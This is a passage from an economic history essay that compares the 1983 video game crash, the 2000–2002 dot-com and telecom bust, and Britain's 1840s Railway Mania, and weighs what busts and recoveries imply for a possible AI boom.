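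On balance, oversupply explains more of the crash than bad games do, although many people believe bad games were the main cause. Hiroshi Yamauchi, Nintendo's president, said in 1986 that Atari had allowed outside developers too much freedom and that "rubbish games" had swamped the market. Alex Smith thinks the crash would have come even if every game had been brilliant, because nobody could have bought them all, but he accepts that weak games damaged trust, particularly Atari's poor home version of Pac-Man. The two causes are hard to separate, because the rush that produced too many games also brought in companies that did not know how to make them.

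Atari's game based on the film *E.T.* was an expensive flop, but Atari had far bigger problems. People often blame the game for the crash and exaggerate how badly it sold. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a public radio series, repeats the claim that shops sent back 3.5 million of 4 million copies, which would leave half a million sold. A chart of Atari's net sales, which Alex Smith and others read from a freeze-frame in a documentary, shows 2.9 million copies in 1982 and minus 600,000 in 1983, when returns exceeded new sales, for a total of 2.3 million over the two years.

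### Atari's losses and the computer price war

Orders to Atari stopped almost completely over Thanksgiving 1982. On December 8 its owner, Warner Communications, announced growth of 15% where it had been forecasting 50%. Atari was still profitable, but investors had expected much more. Warner's shares went from $51 just before the announcement to $29.50 on December 23, a fall of 42%, according to the blogger Dave Farquhar. Imagic, a leading independent publisher, had planned to sell shares to the public on December 10 and had to cancel. Activision managed to float the following year, and the cash carried it through four years of losses. (Alex Smith dates the flotation to March 1983, but Activision's *Form 10-Q* gives June 9.)

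Early in the crash, investment was a poor guide to the industry's health because it kept rising while consumption fell. Watkins found that American consumption in the first half of 1983 was 27% lower than a year earlier, while producers' spending on equipment, research and game licences was 73% higher. Employment of production workers rose 13%, helped by home computers and game software.

Atari's executives talked as though the market was healthy. *VCS Market 'Healthy as Hell' According to Atari Exec* (1983), a trade newsletter report, covered a mid-1983 trade show where Atari's marketing chief, David Ruckert, said that April's cartridge sales were up 10% on the year before. He also estimated that a tenth of American households would buy a VCS in the next twelve months. The sales figure may well have been right, but companies could sell more cartridges and still face disaster because so many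 games were selling at a fraction of their old price.

Home computers were a second problem. Commodore, Texas Instruments and others were cutting prices so fast that some computers cost under $200, and a computer could do more than play games. The price of an Atari 2600 fell from $150 to as little as $59.95. Atari also made computers, and analysts quoted in *Warner Sells Atari to Tramiel* (Sanger, 1984) said Commodore forced it to cut their prices far more than it could afford. Texas Instruments, Mattel and Timex all left the home-computer business within about nine months. Because some of Atari's losses came from a price war over computers, they are a poor measure of how much people still wanted games.

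Sources put Atari's 1983 loss at either $356 million or $536 million because the two figures cover different periods. Time reported on October 17 that Atari had lost $356 million "so far this year", but that total ran only to the middle of the year. A week later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Video games blinking out* put the loss at over $500 million, presumably because the third-quarter results had come out in between. Sanger gives a full-year loss of $538 million, which is close to the higher figure.

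Warner could have afforded to wait for a recovery, but its low share price had made it a takeover target for Rupert Murdoch. In July 1984, Warner sold most of Atari to Jack Tramiel, Commodore's former chief executive, for $240 million in long-term notes and a stake in the new company, but no cash. Atari had about 1,100 employees by then, down from more than 7,000 a year earlier. Warner lost $586 million in 1984 (Los Angeles Times, *Warner Reports Net Loss of $586 Million in '84*), even though profits from its films rose by more than a third.

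### Where the 97% comes from

The famous fall from $3.2 billion to $100 million combines figures from two different organisations. According to Alex Smith, the $3.2 billion figure is for 1983 and came from the Electronic Industries Association, the trade body behind the Consumer Electronics Show. The $100 million figure is for 1985 and came from Nintendo, which used it in the late 1980s. Nintendo had some reason to prefer a low number, since it made the company's success look greater. Neither figure includes arcades or computer games.

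Alex Smith says nobody was tracking video game sales in 1985, so he and another researcher, Ethan Johnson, estimated them from 1984 and 1985 newspapers and trade publications. Their estimate is roughly $200 million, from about a million consoles and 20 million cartridges. This looks plausible, because those quantities would bring in about $180 million at the sale prices Time reported in late 1983 ($59.95 for a console and $5.99 for a game). The estimate has a better basis than Nintendo's. Using it doubles the low point but changes the percentage decline only from 97% to 94%.

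Cartridge sales fell less in units than in revenue. Americans bought about 60 million cartridges in 1982 and 75 million in 1983, more than in any earlier year. Sales then fell 73%, to 20 million in 1985. Much of the lost revenue therefore came from lower prices. These figures also count only purchases. Old cartridges still worked, so people may have kept playing nearly as much as before.

| Year | US home video game sales | Consoles sold | Cartridges sold |
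|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Over $2 billion | | |
| 1982 | About $3 billion | 8 million | 60 million |
| 1983 | $3.2 billion, or $2 billion in a rival count | | 75 million |
| 1985 | $100 million (Nintendo) or about $200 million (Alex Smith) | About 1 million | About 20 million |
| 1988 | $2.3 billion | | |

Sources disagree about whether the peak came in 1982 or 1983. Some attach the $3.2 billion to the earlier year. Others use different counts for 1983, such as the $2 billion in Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia, which would put the peak in 1982. They may disagree partly because they count different things. A shop selling last year's cartridges in the spring has sales but places few orders, so manufacturers' shipments can peak a year before customers' spending. Watkins's figures, which start from shipments and include arcade machines, were already falling in early 1983. Time described sales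 revenue that year as flat, with the number of games sold up by a third.

### What kept going

The crash hit consoles in North America. Arcades had their own slump, which began slightly earlier, though they are often listed among the survivors of the crash. The number of arcades had more than doubled between 1980 and 1982, to 10,000, and at least 2,000 closed in 1983. Profits at Bally, the leading maker of arcade machines, fell 85%. Nobody knows exactly how much money arcades took in, because so much of it was coins. The computer scientist Thomas DeFanti gave a range of $5 billion to $12 billion a year, "depending on whose figures you trust", while Surf Wiki gives $2.9 billion for the United States in 1983.

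The market for computer games grew between 1983 and 1984 and overtook the market for console games. Keen players could move to a Commodore 64, which had better graphics and sound than the Atari 2600, and many of them copied games from friends for free. Home computers then slumped too, and by mid-1985 only one colour magazine about computer games was left in America.

The glut was good for players. The Strong National Museum of Play's *What Video Game Crash* describes 1983 as a "gaming paradise", with plenty to play and very low prices.

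The American crash had little effect in Europe, where most players used home computers and many played locally written games. Britain's small console market shrank, but computer games more than made up for it. Consoles did not overtake computers there until 1991.

Japan is the most important comparison. Nintendo released its Famicom console there on July 15, 1983, eight days after Warner announced the resignation of Atari's chief executive, Ray Kassar. By 1986, 6.5 million Japanese homes had a Famicom, about 19% of the total. Atari missed out on this growth, and TV Digest (1984) reported that by June 1984 it was closing its home video game subsidiary in Japan.

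The crash was not purely American. One estimate of worldwide spending on all games, including arcades, shows a fall of two-thirds between 1982 and 1985. But an observer in late 1983 could have found evidence in Japan that people still liked video games, since customers there were paying full price for new machines. The crowds at American discount bins were weaker evidence, because they showed only that people would buy games at prices that ruined the companies making them.

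### Fad or pause?

Some people in 1983, though not everyone, thought video games were finished. Dan Gutman, who edited a games magazine, later recalled that "video games were officially dead and computers were hot". He renamed the magazine *Computer Games* in October 1983, but people then dismissed home computers as a fad too, and the magazine closed in 1984. A Mattel vice president told *Time* that the day of the big hit looked to be over.

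Other forecasts were more careful. The Christian Science Monitor blamed the slump on boredom and reported that children had rediscovered chess and reading, but it also said that video games, unlike the Hula-Hoop, would not "sink without a trace". In its first issue of 1984, the trade weekly TV Digest predicted that shops would finish clearing old cartridges by the middle of the year, leaving a "more stable, but significantly smaller business". The business did become significantly smaller, but the clearance took until late 1985. In the same article, TV Digest predicted that videodisc players would take off in 1984, but RCA abandoned its player that April.

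The best forecast came from Clive Smith, a consultant at the Yankee Group, who told Time in October 1983: "This is not a fad. Interactive electronic entertainment is here to stay." His forecast was right, and he based it on how primitive the existing games were compared with what was coming, but he gave no date. An investor who acted on it by buying Warner shares or starting a company to make 2600 cartridges would have gained nothing from the games of the 1990s.

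Even people who expected better technology could not necessarily tell what it would be. Much of the excitement in 1983 was about arcade games that played film from laser discs. Arcades ordered some 10,000 copies of the first hit, Dragon's Lair, at about $4,300 each, but the fashion soon passed. The revival came instead from a cheap Japanese console that few Americans had heard of.

### Nintendo and the American recovery

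Nintendo had planned for Atari to sell the Famicom in America, but the deal failed during the crash. Nintendo released the console there itself in October 1985, starting in New York, as the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES).

Retailers were still angry about the 1983 crash, so Nintendo avoided calling the NES a video game console. It called the machine a "control deck" and the cartridges "Game Paks", which loaded from the front like tapes in a video recorder. A toy robot helped get the console into toy shops, and Nintendo promised to refund retailers for anything they could not sell. Nintendo sold about 50,000 consoles in the first season, half of what it had shipped, and expanded nationwide in 1986.

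Timing helped Nintendo a great deal. Alex Smith thinks the same launch would have failed in 1983 or 1984, because shops needed about two years to get rid of their old cartridges. He credits Nintendo with persuading reluctant retailers, but thinks a launch in 1986 might have gone even better. On this view, part of the recovery was automatic, because demand had survived and someone was likely to serve it once the surplus was gone.

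Nintendo's rules were meant to stop the surplus from coming back. Each console and each authorised cartridge contained a chip, and games ran only if the two chips matched. This gave Nintendo control over who could publish, which Atari never had. Nintendo limited most outside publishers to five games a year, though some got round this by setting up second companies. Publishers also had to pay for their cartridges in full before Nintendo made them and could not return any, so they lost their own money if they ordered too many. In 1982, everyone had an incentive to order too much because somebody else might end up with the unsold stock.

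Nintendo's rules led to accusations that it was a monopolist and drove some American publishers to Sega, its main rival. It is hard to tell how much the rules contributed to the recovery, since Nintendo introduced them along with a better machine, when store shelves were empty. But other console makers adopted most of them, which suggests that people in the industry thought the rules worked.

By 1988 annual American sales had reached $2.3 billion, with about 70% of the market going to Nintendo. That was still below the $3.2 billion of 1983, and the gap was wider after inflation, since prices had risen by nearly a fifth. A figure of $5 billion circulates for 1989, which would mean a full recovery, but it is hard to reconcile with later industry data. The *SOTI Report* from IDSA, the industry's trade association, put console and computer games together at just over $5.5 billion in 1998, though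 the two figures may not count the same things. Sales probably passed the 1983 peak, before adjusting for inflation, around the end of the 1980s, five or six years after the crash.

Few of the old firms benefited from the recovery. Atari kept a small share of the console market, Mattel nearly went bankrupt, and Coleco moved on to Cabbage Patch dolls. Japanese companies led the business for years afterwards. IDSA's report dates the "modern-day video game industry" from the arrival of the NES in 1985.

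### What the comparison can support

American console sales fell by about 94% and took five or six years to recover, mostly to the benefit of companies that had not been in the market at the peak. That was an impressive recovery, and it shows that a product can survive such a fall. People who say that video games "crashed 97% and came back bigger than ever" usually measure the fall by American console revenue in 1985 and the recovery by today's worldwide revenue for every kind of game. The invented battery example mixes two measures in the same way.

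The 1983 case does not show that the crash was good for games. Japan had the same technology and no comparable crash in consoles, and nearly a fifth of its homes had a Famicom by the time the American market began to recover. Nintendo learned from Atari's mistakes, but at least some of its controls on publishers would probably have existed without the crash, because it was already licensing outside publishers in Japan for a fee of 30% per cartridge.

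A bust today would resemble the one in 1983 if companies had made too much of something that people still wanted. The failure of most sellers would then be weak evidence about whether the product will last. Chinese solar-panel makers are a fairly close match. By 2024 they had built far more factory capacity than the world needed, prices fell below cost and the companies lost billions, while people installed more panels than ever. A collapse among hundreds of similar apps built on the same few AI models would also fit, particularly if use of the models kept rising.

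The 1983 crash is not a good comparison for virtual-reality headsets, because their problem was a lack of demand, which selling off unsold stock would not solve. A bust among companies that had borrowed to build data centres would not be much like 1983 either. The game companies' domestic investment, including research and licences, was $262 million in 1982 by Watkins's count, or about 7% of that year's American sales. They had very little expensive infrastructure to pay off, and there was no long wait for customers to find a use for it.

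Another difference is that people could keep playing video games even if almost every company that made them failed. A child with a 2600 could go on using it after Atari's sale, at no cost to Atari. An online service might not survive its owner's failure, because it stops when the owner turns off the servers. Every use of an AI model also costs money, which was Doctorow's objection to the railroad comparison.

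Finally, video games are an odd precedent for a transformative technology, because they probably are not one. DeFanti, who made the strongest claims for them at the time, thought they had largely removed people's fear of computers. He also calculated that they earned three times as much as Hollywood, but only by assuming that arcades took in $10 billion a year. Later, gamers' demand for better pictures paid for much of the development of the graphics chips that AI now runs on. But most of the economy does not use video games to produce anything, so they are not a general-purpose technology like electricity or computing. They are an application of computing, and they recovered partly because chips kept getting better and cheaper throughout the crash, for reasons that had little to do with Atari.

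## The dot-com and telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

Two industries failed in what people usually think of as a single internet crash in 2000. Dot-coms sold goods or ran services on the web, and telecom companies laid the fibre-optic cables that carried the traffic between cities and continents. Telecom was the much larger investment. In *Technology manias* (2008), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko puts real capital spending at $10 billion to $20 billion for American dot-coms and about $150 billion for telecom. The two industries also left very different things behind.

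### Internet companies

The Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, and fell 78% to its low of 1,114 in early October 2002. Amazon's shares fell 94%, from about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in the autumn of 2001. Yet Amazon's sales rose every year, from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.9 billion in 2002.

The number of companies that failed is harder to establish. Out-Law's *Nearly 5,000 internet companies have gone since 2000* reports a count by Webmergers, a research firm that tracked sales of internet businesses. In the three years after the peak, at least 962 companies with substantial outside funding shut down or declared bankruptcy, 333 of them in the first half of 2001. Another 3,892 internet businesses found buyers, some at good prices and some in distress. The headline combines the two groups, so four-fifths of the companies it counts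 as "gone" had been sold. The count also leaves out companies that neither closed nor were sold, so it can't give a failure rate.

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) calculated a survival rate for internet businesses in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, a working paper that a journal published the following year. They began with 1,142 proposals that entrepreneurs had sent to one venture capital fund, whether or not anyone financed them. They removed businesses that did not earn their revenue through the internet, those that never launched a product and a few with missing data, which left 788. In 2004, 48% of these were still offering the service in the original proposal, either independently or under a new owner.

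Kirsch found that people tend to guess that about 90% of dot-coms failed, according to The Bulletin's *Survival lessons from archives of dot-com era*. That implies a survival rate of about 10%, much lower than 48%. The 48% depends on definitions, though. Treating the 57 survivors that other companies bought as failures would lower it to about 41%, and including the 205 internet businesses that never launched would lower it to 38%. Doing both would lower it to 32%, which is still about three times what people guess.

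Measured by the share of firms that closed, the dot-com bust was a fairly ordinary shakeout. On average, about 14% of dot-coms closed each year, compared with 15% of American carmakers in 1900–1909 and 15% of television makers in 1950–1952. Even in 2004, the worst year for dot-coms, the closure rate was lower than in the tyre industry in 1921, when 30% of manufacturers left. However, a website is cheaper to keep running than a car factory, so some of the surviving dot-coms may have been barely operating.

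Survival is also a poor measure of what investors got back. A company that shrank to a few people could count as a survivor even if it had lost all its backers' money. Companies with venture capital were no more likely to last than those without it. Many investors at the time believed that an internet company had to get big fast to shut out competitors. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that this belief put too much money into too few companies and discouraged other founders from starting at all. The high survival rate is consistent with their theory, but the low cost of running a website could also explain it.

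The bust hurt new companies. New commitments to internet-related venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. In Goldfarb and colleagues' model, investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones stop funding both, so a crash can keep sensible small start-ups from getting money. This is a good reason to doubt that the crash itself helped the internet.

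### Use never fell

The table shows approximate internet use during the bust and in the years after. The first column of figures is based on estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, and the second is based on estimates from the US Census Bureau. The traffic growth figures come from estimates by Odlyzko and the analyst Shing Yin, both reported in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003).

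| Year | Internet users worldwide | US online retail sales | Growth in US internet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 280 million | $15 billion | About 100% |
| 2000 | 410 million | $28 billion | About 100% |
| 2001 | 500 million | $34 billion | About 100% |
| 2002 | 660 million | $45 billion | 85% |
| 2003 | 780 million | $57 billion | |
| 2004 | 900 million | $70 billion | |
| 2005 | 1 billion | $90 billion | |

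Users and sales both grew roughly threefold or more between 1999 and 2005, and neither fell in any year. The traffic figures are less certain, but no estimate shows a decline. Merrill Lynch, using data from the US telecom regulator, estimated that data traffic grew only 48% in the year to June 2001.

The number of public websites had been growing by about 700,000 a year, but it grew by only 200,000 between 2000 and 2001, according to figures in Pew Research Center's *The dot-com meltdown and the Web*. Pew's own survey, which ended the day before the September 11 attacks, found that 12% of American internet users had seen a favourite site go out of business and 17% had been asked to pay for something that used to be free.

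Most of those users found another site that offered the same thing free, and about a third gave up looking for it online, so very few can have paid. Someone who judged the web in 2001 by its users' willingness to pay would have concluded that it had a weak future. But the money eventually came from advertisers, and Odlyzko recalls that in 2000 most people saw no business case for online advertising or online search. This limits the pessimists' argument that a bust reveals who really wants a product, because willingness to pay during a bust is a useful test only if the product's eventual business model already exists.

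### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Telecom companies built networks for demand that did not exist. During the boom, executives, journalists and officials repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three months. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by about 12.5 in a year and by nearly 25,000 in four years. Traffic actually about doubled each year from 1997 to 2000, growing roughly 16-fold over the four years.

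The claim had once been close to true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 as people discovered the web. It then went back to doubling each year, but the claim kept spreading. The Telecommunications Industry Association later traced it to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, a large telecom company. In April 1998 a US Commerce Department paper repeated the claim, which allowed others to cite the US government for it. Odlyzko (2010) explains in *off-topic*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, that the paper credited UUNet, WorldCom's internet business, by way of another company's white paper.

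Odlyzko says that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, WorldCom's executives were describing the capacity of UUNet's own network, though people who quoted them often took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic when a company builds ahead of demand, so its growth was not evidence that customers were coming.

Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, published during the boom while he worked at AT&T's research laboratories, gives the real rate of traffic growth as 100% a year. But the managers of AT&T's own internet service were telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year until he talked them out of it at the end of 2000. He was surprised that many of them were disappointed, because AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold, so the lower industry figure meant that the company was gaining market share rather than losing it.

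In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers why those who knew that claims of explosive internet growth were false had kept quiet. Some had not wanted to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others had found the claims useful, because expansion plans drew little scrutiny while people believed the internet was growing that fast. These answers give little hope that markets will spot such errors, since the best-informed people lacked a strong reason to speak up.

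### Debt and the fall in prices

Optical engineering made the mistake much worse. New equipment could send many colours of light down one strand of fibre, each carrying a separate channel. Between 1998 and 2001, according to figures from The Economist quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), companies increased the amount of fibre in the ground fivefold and the capacity of each strand rose 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore rose 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold. Odlyzko estimated that average traffic on American internet backbones was about 300 gigabits per second by late 2002. One fibre with 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second each could have carried more than twice that, although no single fibre could reach all the places the traffic was going.

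Most of the new networks had borrowed heavily and planned to resell capacity to other firms, so they needed income quickly and could not wait for customers as a company with no debt might have. Tim Stronge of the research firm TeleGeography, interviewed in *The Irrational Exuberance of Submarine Cable Bubbles* (Miller, 2017), thinks they failed because prices fell so fast. Each company had to match its competitors' prices and then could not make its debt payments. A TeleGeography study reported by Light Reading found that lease prices on long-distance routes had dropped an average of 70% in two years.

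Global Crossing failed even though its forecast of demand was right. It planned the first transatlantic cable not owned by a group of established phone companies, hoping to serve newcomers whom those companies would otherwise overcharge. According to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), the plan assumed that demand would double each year, which it did. But the company wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fibre, permits and cable-laying ships. Rivals who believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days got all three, and Global Crossing added to its troubles by expanding on land. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Investors who correctly forecast a technology's growth can therefore still lose everything if their competitors overestimate it.

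WorldCom followed in July 2002, after admitting to accounting fraud. More than 60 telecom companies went bankrupt in all. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, counts 19 national networks in 2001. AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 never filed for bankruptcy, so Hogendorn overstates the failures in writing that almost all the networks were in bankruptcy the next year.

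Suppliers suffered too. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 to about $1. Odlyzko's figure of $150 billion is a better measure of the labour and materials that went into the networks than estimates of the total loss, which often reach $1 trillion and count the value of shares and bonds.

### How much of the fibre was dark?

People often claim that 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused, or "dark", four years after the crash. For example, Dave Smith (2025) repeats the claim in the Fortune article *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* without giving a source.

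The upper figure of 95% is older than the claim suggests. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported it in June 2001, and The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) applied it to city cables that January. The figure may come partly from a misunderstanding. In March 2001, Merrill Lynch estimated that American networks were using an average of 3% of their available capacity. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, thinks people confused this with the share of fibre that was lit. Merrill Lynch put that share at 35% in the same study, which would leave 65% dark.

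TeleGeography's estimate, from around the start of 2003, was much closer to the popular claim. It found that only 10% of fibres carried traffic, and that only 10% of the available channels on those fibres were in use. The network could therefore be called 90% dark by fibre count, or 99% empty by potential capacity. Across these sources, estimates of the dark share in the first years after the crash ranged from two-thirds to 95%.

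Measurements for 2004 or later are hard to find, but the claim could still be about right for that date. If nine in ten channels were free on the fibres already in use, traffic could grow tenfold before the average carrier had to light another strand. Tenfold growth would take nearly four years at 2002's rate. The claim is less alarming if the share of dark fibre stayed the same while the internet grew enormously, as it could have.

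Some of the dark fibre was sensible spare capacity. Fibre is cheap compared with permits and digging, so it makes sense for a carrier opening a trench to install far more strands than it needs, up to 432 in one cable, along with some empty ducts. A new network should therefore be mostly empty, but too many companies made the mistake of building one at the same time.

Hogendorn found that more than half of the new route mileage consisted of swaps and leases, where one company used another's duct or fibre, so several "national networks" could share one trench. He concludes that companies overdid the swaps and leases but did not build too many physical routes. This seems a fair correction to stories of many parallel trenches, but it does not rule out a glut, because he measured route miles, and most of the excess was in the number of strands and how much each could carry.

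Some people in the industry overcorrected and warned of a shortage that never came. All of them represented companies that sold fibre or equipment. In 2002 OFS, a fibre manufacturer, assumed that peak use was ten times the average of 10.7%, which gave 107%, and warned of a shortage by winter. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association said some callers might not get a dial tone. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would put peak use at around 60%.

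### Did the excess leave something useful?

Many people think the waste was worth it. Soon after the crash, *Life Beyond the Bubbles*, in Communications of the ACM, listed what speculators had paid for: a great communications network, millions of experienced users and a large pool of skilled people. Fibre is an example of the productive bubble DeLong describes. A bankrupt network's new owners have much less debt to repay, so they can charge little more than the network costs to run, and other companies can start services that would have lost money at the old prices.

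Parts of this did happen. Stronge said in 2017 that almost all the undersea cables in use over the previous 15 years had gone through bankruptcy. Those cables carried internet traffic between continents as internet use spread from the United States to the rest of the world, so undersea cable is the best evidence for the argument. On land, dark fibre was coming into use by 2006, according to Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006).

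However, much of the old fibre on land probably never carried any traffic. Odlyzko has the impression from talking to people in the industry that carriers left a lot of it dark because better fibre came on the market, though he says he would love to see real data. Around 2013, *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM reported that much of the boom's capacity was still dark, though nobody had a clear idea how much. Yet companies had laid 19 million miles of new fibre in 2011, the most since 2000. Old cable can't serve places it doesn't reach, so a line between New York and Chicago doesn't help an office building in Kansas.

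The empty ducts did better than the fibre. Carriers commonly buried four and filled one. Lumen, an American network company, has since pulled modern fibre through spare ducts on more than 24,000 miles of its routes, and its technology chief says in Converge Digest's *Lumen deploys Corning's SMF-28 ULL fiber* that this is difficult for networks without them. Lumen now plans to add 34 million miles of fibre between cities by the end of 2028, much of it to connect AI data centres. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) notes that the expansion uses extra duct from the dot-com years. ("Fibre miles" count each strand separately, so one mile of cable can contain hundreds.)

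This benefit came very late. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar spent in 2000 would have grown to $5.43 by 2025, so a duct that sat empty for those 25 years has to save more than five times its original cost to have been worth burying early. Few can have saved that much. The benefit also depended on ducts lasting for decades. A bust in equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years, as AI chips may, would leave much less for later companies to use.

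Customers and the buyers of failed networks gained from low prices. *Dark Fiber* (Corbato and Cotter, 2005) describes how American universities began acquiring dark fibre for their own research networks. Level 3 bought a rival network, WilTel, in December 2005 and later took over Global Crossing. Both Level 3 and Qwest eventually became part of Lumen. Shareholders and bondholders paid for most of these gains. Some bystanders also lost out. The street outside one Seattle-area business was dug up for cables 28 times in about a decade, and the business still had no fibre connection.

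The hardest part of the argument to test is whether the internet would have grown as fast without the excess. Some new building was certainly necessary. Network engineers told Odlyzko that a shortage of capacity had partly caused the slowdown in traffic growth in 1997. But after 1998 optical equipment improved so much that existing cables could have handled the real growth in demand on most routes. The bottleneck was the "last mile" between the network and people's homes, where companies had built comparatively little during the boom.

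Internet traffic growth seems to have slowed after long-distance capacity prices collapsed, which suggests that cheap capacity wasn't driving it. Traffic had doubled each year in the early 1990s, long before the glut, and it doubled again in 2001. It then grew 85% in 2002, and transatlantic traffic rose about 40% in 2005, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006). The slowdown is weak evidence, because growth rates usually decline as a network gets bigger, and they might have declined faster at higher prices. Prices also fell partly because of the surplus and partly because companies such as Global Crossing broke the old phone companies' hold on the market, which a smaller boom might also have achieved.

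The excess probably made the internet cheaper and somewhat larger in the mid-2000s, but it is unlikely to have decided whether the internet succeeded. In 2008 Odlyzko judged that about $100 billion of long-distance fibre had been a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. That is a little harsh, because the ducts were later used. But he called the dot-coms a roaring success for society, and thought that Yahoo! alone had more than paid for all the silly and fraudulent ones. The bubble's benefits therefore came mainly from the cheap, risky companies and their ideas, although people who argue that bubbles are productive usually point to the cables.

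### How long each measure took to recover

| Measure | Peak | Low | Fall | Back to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq index | 5,132 (March 2000) | 1,114 (October 2002) | 78% | 2015 |
| Amazon's share price | $107 (December 1999) | $6 (autumn 2001) | 94% | 2009 |
| Investment by US broadband providers | $118.1 billion (2000) | $57.0 billion (2003) | 52% | Not by 2024 |
| US investment in communication structures | $19.6 billion (2001) | $14.5 billion (2003) | 26% | 2006 |
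| Internet users and online sales | None | None | None | Never fell |

Amazon's shares took about ten years to regain their peak, and the Nasdaq index took fifteen. The typical dot-com investor did worse than both figures suggest. Amazon is famous because it survived and grew, so using it as an example skews the picture toward success. The Nasdaq drops companies that fail and adds new ones, and much of its recovery came from businesses that were small, private or not yet founded in 2000. The index's recovery in 2015 did not help people who had held shares in failed companies such as Pets.com, which spent $300 million in 268 days before closing.

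Telecom investment has never returned to its peak. The highest annual figure since then in USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) is $102.4 billion, for 2022, and USTelecom's *New Report* (2025) gives $89.6 billion for 2024. Consumer prices rose about 80% between 2000 and 2024, so investment in 2024 was less than half its peak in real terms. Construction investment did recover, with FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures*, a US government series that covers communication structures, passing its 2001 level in 2006.

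The 2000 peak in investment was a response to demand that never existed, so even a healthy internet industry had no reason to repeat it. When a peak was a mistake, a comparison with the years before the boom is a better measure of a technology's recovery than the time it takes to return to the peak. Even at its low point in 2003, investment was slightly above the $55.1 billion that providers had invested in 1996.

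Some people predicted the recovery well at the time. At a Wharton conference soon after the crash, Michael Parekh of Goldman Sachs predicted that technology investment would be weak for five years and then return. "The future is still there, it's just going to take a lot longer," he said, according to Knowledge at Wharton. He was almost exactly right about construction. In early 2003, Webmergers forecast that the shakeout was nearly over and that a second wave of rapid but saner growth would follow. Both forecasters could see that customers were using the internet more each year, which was better evidence than share prices.

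The internet is the most popular example of a technology that crashed and came back, but between 2000 and 2002 its use kept growing while share prices fell. Its recovery can reassure people about other technologies in that position, but it offers no precedent for a technology that people have started to abandon.

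## The British Railway Mania of the 1840s and Carlota Perez's theory

British railways kept gaining business in the late 1840s while their shares fell, as the internet did after 2000. The railway boom was much larger relative to the economy. Odlyzko puts real investment in the Railway Mania at £200 million, about 40% of a year's national output, compared with 1.5% for the American telecom boom. The mania is also a model case for the economist Carlota Perez, who thinks that a crash comes about halfway through every technological revolution and that a golden age can follow it. Hers is the most ambitious version of the optimists' argument because she means it as a general pattern.

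### How the mania worked

Anyone could propose a railway, but promoters needed Parliament's approval to force landowners to sell the land for it. As Odlyzko explains in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), promoters had to submit plans by November 30, and Parliament held hearings in the next session. Construction usually began about a year after approval and took several more years. The miles Parliament authorised are therefore a good measure of speculation, while the miles in service show what companies had built.

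Most new companies sold their shares on instalments. Buyers paid a deposit, and the company demanded the rest over several years in a series of "calls". *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, by Gareth Campbell, examines this arrangement, which made a small stake very risky. Suppose an investor has paid £2 towards a £20 share and still owes £18. If fully paid shares trade at £22, the part-paid share is worth £4, twice what the investor paid. If they trade at £18, the part-paid share is worth nothing, and the investor must still pay the remaining £18 when the company calls for it.

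Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, when enthusiasm began to rise, and 4,538 miles in 1846. The table's figures for miles in service and revenue per mile come from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). The last column multiplies them, so it only roughly estimates the industry's income.

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Implied total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
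| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £7.3 million |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 | £10.4 million |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1848 | | 5,127 | £2,560 | £13.1 million |
| 1849 | | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |
| 1851 | | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

Share prices peaked before construction did. The best-known index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849. Authorisations peaked in 1846, and construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, not far below the national government's whole budget of about £50 million. Judging by construction, the industry would have seemed to be thriving in 1847, two years after its shares had begun to fall. Even in 1850 companies were investing more than in any year before 1845. Their shareholders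 had no enthusiasm left, but a line had to be finished to earn even a little.

Railway traffic kept growing, as far as revenue measures it. On the rough figures in the table, the industry's revenue about doubled between 1844 and 1851, with a dip in 1849 that is too small to trust. Growth was probably faster than that, because Odlyzko elsewhere gives a lower starting figure, £5.07 million for the year to June 1844. But the network tripled in length, so the average mile of track earned about a third less and was becoming a worse investment.

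### What investors got

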